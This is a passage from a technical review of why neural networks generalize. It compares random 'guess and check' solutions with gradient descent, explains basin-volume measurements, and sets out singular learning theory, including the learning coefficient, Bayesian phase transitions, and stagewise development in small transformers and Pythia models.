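The gap in percentage points can also mislead when both methods are improving. In the two-weight classifier, it shrinks from 8.3 points to 0.8 although gradient descent's error stays at three quarters of the random error. For the base model on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent made 58% as many errors as random solutions at 30 images and 46% as many at 600, so its relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio rose from 60% to 72%, so gradient descent's advantage shrank by both measures.

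MNIST has 60,000 training images, a hundred times as many as the largest set here. The conclusion that the path hardly matters at that size depends on two untested assumptions: that the gap keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off, and that networks with binary weights behave much like those with ordinary weights.

The amount of data can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Two of Yang and colleagues' tasks had training sets of only 40 points and 250 MNIST images, within the range where Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent did much better. The studies also differ in their tasks, network widths and kinds of weights, and any of these could matter.

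### Width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyzes guess and check in matrix factorization, with and without a nonlinearity. Matrix factorization fits a product of weight matrices to limited measurements, as in the matrix completion tasks described earlier. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the layers get wider and better as more layers are added. The width result is a case where guessing is provably worse than gradient descent.

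In a very wide linear network with two layers of random weights, each entry of the product matrix is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers. A random solution that matches the known entries then has almost arbitrary values in the missing ones. But a product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one, so the known entries help determine the missing ones. For example, if a two-by-two rank-one matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second, the remaining entry must be 6. This gives an intuition for why depth helps guessing when the target has low rank.

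Results for other networks don't follow this pattern:

| Study | Random solutions in wider networks | Random solutions in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (matrix factorization) | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein (up to 32 images) | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues (30 to 600 images) | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
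| *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (spiral) | Not varied | Better |

So the architecture's contribution depends on whether the functions it makes common among random weights suit the task, and width or depth alone doesn't determine it.

### Volumes around single solutions

A different kind of test starts from a trained network and estimates the volume of the region around it in weight space where the network behaves in nearly the same way. It works for much larger networks. The program picks a random direction, moves along it until the behaviour has changed by a set amount, and records the distance r. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

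The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. With 10,000 weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about 10⁴³ times as much, and a sample of a few hundred directions almost certainly misses the longest ones. Scherlis and Belrose found that the plain method typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, they used Adam's records of past gradients to find flat directions, sampled those more often, and corrected for the uneven sampling. They also weighted each point by its probability under the random initialization, because otherwise a direction that never affects the output would make the volume infinite.

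They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, and estimated a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that a random initialization would behave almost exactly like the trained model. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, but even a much better one would leave no hope of finding such a model by guessing. This doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which is about the relative volumes of good and bad solutions, because a tiny region may still be far larger than the alternatives.

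To make that comparison they used poisoned training, which Huang and colleagues had used to find bad solutions on purpose. For an image classifier with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, the region around the poisoned network was larger than the one around the normal network during much of training, but ended up smaller. The order changed at around step 30,000, when the two networks' losses on new images also diverged sharply.

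Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they doubt its strongest form, in which training is exactly equivalent to Bayesian sampling. Their counterexample is a bowl-shaped loss. If its curvature is 1 in one direction and 4 in another, Bayesian sampling at low loss spreads the weights about twice as far in the flatter direction. Gradient flow from equally spread starting points multiplies the spread in the two directions by e⁻ᵗ and e⁻⁴ᵗ, so after 2 units of time it is about 400 times larger in the flatter direction. They therefore prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume but the distribution inside it can be anything.

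Testing even the weaker version requires knowing how often training reaches each kind of solution. One proposal is to measure the volume of starting points that lead to a given final behaviour, since that volume is the probability that training produces the behaviour. Singular learning theory, the subject of the next section, instead studies the volume of weights near one solution whose loss is below a threshold, and how fast that volume shrinks as the threshold falls.

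### More data, smaller basins

Poisoned networks are an easy comparison because they are built to be bad. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared ordinary solutions with better ones. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the volume around each network using only the loss on a small dataset that all the networks fitted.

On MNIST, networks trained on 60 images had test accuracies of about 67%, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached almost 98%. Both kinds fitted the 60 images, but the basins of the better networks were much smaller. So the landscape of the small dataset contains solutions with high test accuracy that training on that dataset doesn't find. This supports the idea that training favours large basins, but it also means that larger basins don't always have better test accuracy.

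The basins shrink as the dataset grows, because new examples raise the loss for weight changes that used to be harmless. Basins of poorly generalizing networks shrink faster or disappear, until those of better networks are the largest left. For image classification, Fan and colleagues found that the longest distance r from the solution to the edge of its basin follows a power law in the number of examples. For one MNIST network, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortens r by about a third. With thousands of weights, that reduces the basin's volume by a factor with hundreds of digits or more.

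The measurements are rough because they cover only the part of a basin that straight lines from the solution can reach, and the longest of 500 random directions dominates each estimate. In image classification the differences were large enough to outweigh these errors, but on two other tasks, separating a spiral and modular arithmetic, they were about as large as the variation between runs. On those two tasks, training sometimes ended in smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many small basins that their total volume is the largest. This is possible, so measuring individual basins can't refute the volume hypothesis.

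The distinction between the volume of one basin and the total volume matters for grokking. When Fan and colleagues prolonged training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes, test accuracy rose sharply while the basin around the network steadily shrank. Yet *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, described earlier, found that generalizing solutions took up more of the weight space. The two findings are compatible if these solutions are spread over many small basins, but nobody has counted the basins.

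## Singular learning theory and stages of training

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, describes an ideal statistical learner rather than a training run. Since 2023, researchers have also used it to explain why real networks learn in stages. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains these stages by following the training trajectory.

### Fit against volume

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior probability for each setting. After seeing n examples, it multiplies each prior probability by e^(−nL) and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Here L is the setting's average loss on the examples, and the loss must be a negative log-likelihood such as cross-entropy.

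Suppose L is now the lowest loss in some region of weight space. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L contribute much to the region's posterior probability, because e^(−nL) falls off quickly above that. If the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss is proportional to ε^c, the region's total is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−c). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

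F ≈ nL + c log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The exponent c is the learning coefficient, usually written λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for a single minimum. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when n is small.

In a regular model, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, and c is half the number of weights. For a regular model with two weights, the low-loss region is an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so c is 1. The minima of the two-weight network instead form the curve ab = 1, and the loss is below ε wherever ab is within √(2ε) of 1. Around any short piece of the curve, this low-loss region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so c is 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 divides the ellipse's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10.

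The coefficient is 1/2 both at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, and at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is just over 100, so it doesn't measure sharpness. Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, reversible change of variables leaves the coefficient the same. The rescaling objection to flatness therefore doesn't apply to the true coefficient.

Because n grows faster than log n, the balance between fit and volume changes as data accumulate. The table compares a simple region, with L = 0.10 and c = 2, with a complex one, with L = 0.05 and c = 10:

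| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 51.1 |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 119.1 |
| 1,120 | 126.0 | 126.2 |
| 1,250 | 139.3 | 133.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 592.1 |

The two regions are equally probable at about 1,120 examples. The odds change abruptly around that point, in what is called a Bayesian phase transition, from about 190 to 1 for the simple region at 1,000 examples to about 230 to 1 for the complex region at 1,250.

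Watanabe's theory also implies that the Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about c/n. For a regular model with a billion weights and a billion examples, this excess is 0.5. If c were a million instead, it would be 0.001. The result assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source of the data exactly.

### Estimating the coefficient

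Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near a trained network. Starting at the trained weights w*, the sampler repeatedly takes a small step down the loss of a random batch, adds a pull back towards w*, and adds random noise. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The noise is set so that each direction in which the loss forms a bowl adds (log n)/(2n) to the average loss. The steepness of the bowl doesn't matter, because steeper bowls keep the samples closer to the bottom. Each such direction therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate, while directions in which the loss is constant add nothing.

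The pull towards w* complicates this. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for quadratic losses, in which a direction with curvature s adds

½ × τs / (τs + γ)

where τ is n/log n and γ is the strength of the pull. For the two-weight network with 1,000 examples, a weak pull (γ = 1) gives about 0.50 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A strong one (γ = 100) gives 0.37 at the first point and 0.50 at the second. So the estimate can depend on sharpness even though the true coefficient doesn't.

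Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true coefficients are known, and found it accurate. They also trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimated coefficients and better test accuracy, even though training loss fell to almost zero in most runs. As with flatness, this correlation can't establish that a low coefficient causes good predictions.

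### Bayesian transitions and training transitions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyse. It squeezes six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them, and only one input is active at a time. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many of the stationary points, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon:

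| Stationary point | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with one positive offset | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

In the plain pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and its offset can vary without changing the loss. In the hexagon, varying any of the three changes the loss, which adds 3/2 to the learning coefficient.

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, the change occurred between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the theory works for a Bayesian learner even at modest sample sizes.

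They then trained the network on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent, starting near a square. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of the known stationary points, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. They never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior for 1,000 examples favours the hexagon. Some runs instead went from the plain pentagon to the version with a positive offset. That version has the same coefficient as the hexagon but a higher loss, so the two main terms of the free energy favour the hexagon at every n.

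Chen and colleagues hypothesize that every transition in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two regions, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The reverse need not hold, because a posterior can shift between distant regions as n grows, while a training run has to cross the space between them. They point out that the regions may be far apart or separated by high barriers, or that the move may be rare. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

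### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in two larger networks. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off. They looked for changes in what the networks had learned only after setting these boundaries.

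| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and uses token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learn to continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
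| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalization weights fall to zero |

Each network also had a final stage in which the researchers found no significant change. The main stages appeared again in five training runs of each network with different random seeds.

Researchers can use this method to find when a network is changing without knowing what to look for. For the regression network, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries. But two of the boundaries were already clear in the loss, and the exact boundaries depend on how much researchers smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as level.

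The evidence is a match in timing, and Hoogland and colleagues call for further work to establish a causal link. The 2025 journal version replaces "drives" in the title with "and".

The estimated coefficient fell in several stages, in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and in the regression network after step 40,000. The coefficient rises in the usual examples of Bayesian transitions, like the one in the table of free energies, and a network also becomes more complex as it learns in saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A fall in c at constant loss lowers the free energy, so the formula allows such simplification, but there is no full theory of when it happens in training.

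The same reasoning applies to grokking. If a memorizing solution and a generalizing one fit the training data equally well, their free energies differ by about log n times the difference between their learning coefficients. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact coefficients for shallow networks with quadratic units, in both the lazy and the feature-learning regime.

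### Larger language models

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on the estimates. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, it should be possible to store the weights less precisely. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients generally needed more values. For models of up to 6.9 billion weights, the relation was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98).

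This supports the idea that the estimates reflect something about how precisely a network's weights must be set. But the estimates rose steadily during training, so they will correlate with any other quantity that does the same. The straight lines also leave out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

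Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, it almost entirely determined the samples. The usual estimate therefore may not describe the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights at this scale.

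They then measured the neighbourhood in which the predictions stay the same, separately for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks. There, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, with only about 0.03% left over at one typical setting. The estimate in effect counts the directions steeper than some threshold. Since the curvatures had no gap between large and small values, the count kept rising as the threshold fell.

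Ji and colleagues also tested whether this local geometry indicates what the parts of a network do. They switched off components to identify 26 that help the model close brackets, then followed all 144 components through 154 checkpoints. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But pairing each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across the model gave 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend shared across components. At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by removal effect, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

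### From the ideal learner to a training run

In the free energy formula, n is the number of examples, not training steps. Chen and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 training examples, so the posterior stayed the same while the network went through several stages. A language model that reads each text once does see more examples as it trains, but each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, while the posterior can shift to a distant region.

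Proponents acknowledge this gap. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland says the strategy is to model stochastic gradient descent as idealized Bayesian learning, then test the resulting predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but each success supports only the prediction tested. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary training.

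Other researchers are trying to derive a link from the training process. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, with reasonable settings, the weights settle locally into a version of the posterior adjusted for which regions a run can reach. This limited reach could explain the missing move to the hexagon. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that training minimizes a different free energy, in which the step size, not the number of examples, sets the balance between low loss and spread-out weights.

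*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with very small steps and noise that is equally strong in every direction. The analysis suggests that the noise moves the weights along the zero-loss set towards places where the volume of low-loss weights shrinks more slowly.

For example, if the two-weight network has a target of 0 instead of 1, its loss is (ab)²/2, which is zero on both axes. The learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, including the origin, where they cross, but the low-loss volume is larger at the origin by a factor of log(1/ε). The valley around each axis widens towards the origin. According to Larsson's approximate calculation, the weights drift along an axis to the origin and stay there.

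This gives a reason why noisy training would favor the same solutions as Bayesian learning, at least in this idealized case. Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to the limit the analysis describes, and the results don't cover ReLU networks or the uneven noise of real batches. They also concern a fixed dataset and shrinking steps, whereas Watanabe's results concern a growing dataset.

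Another difficulty is that the coefficient being estimated is defined only at a minimum, and weights saved during training usually aren't at one. Suppose the loss is x²/2, there are 1,000 examples and the pull toward the starting point has strength 1. At the minimum, the estimate is 0.50. At x = 0.1, where the loss is only 0.005 higher, it is −0.23, because the sampler finds weights with lower loss than the starting point. Chen and colleagues also got negative estimates at some points of their toy model, though the values were still in the right order.

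Hoogland and colleagues reply that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates throughout training, but they regard the reason as an open question. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the loss with a measure of how far the predictions moved from those of the saved network, which is lowest at the saved weights by definition. Scherlis and Belrose give the same reason for using changes in the output in their volume estimates. Estimates made this way measure how much the weights can vary without changing what the network does, which isn't quite the quantity in Watanabe's formula.

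All the minima of the two-weight network have the same learning coefficient and the same loss. So even with an exact coefficient, the main terms of the free energy can't predict where on the curve of minima a run ends, whereas the conserved value of a² − b² can.
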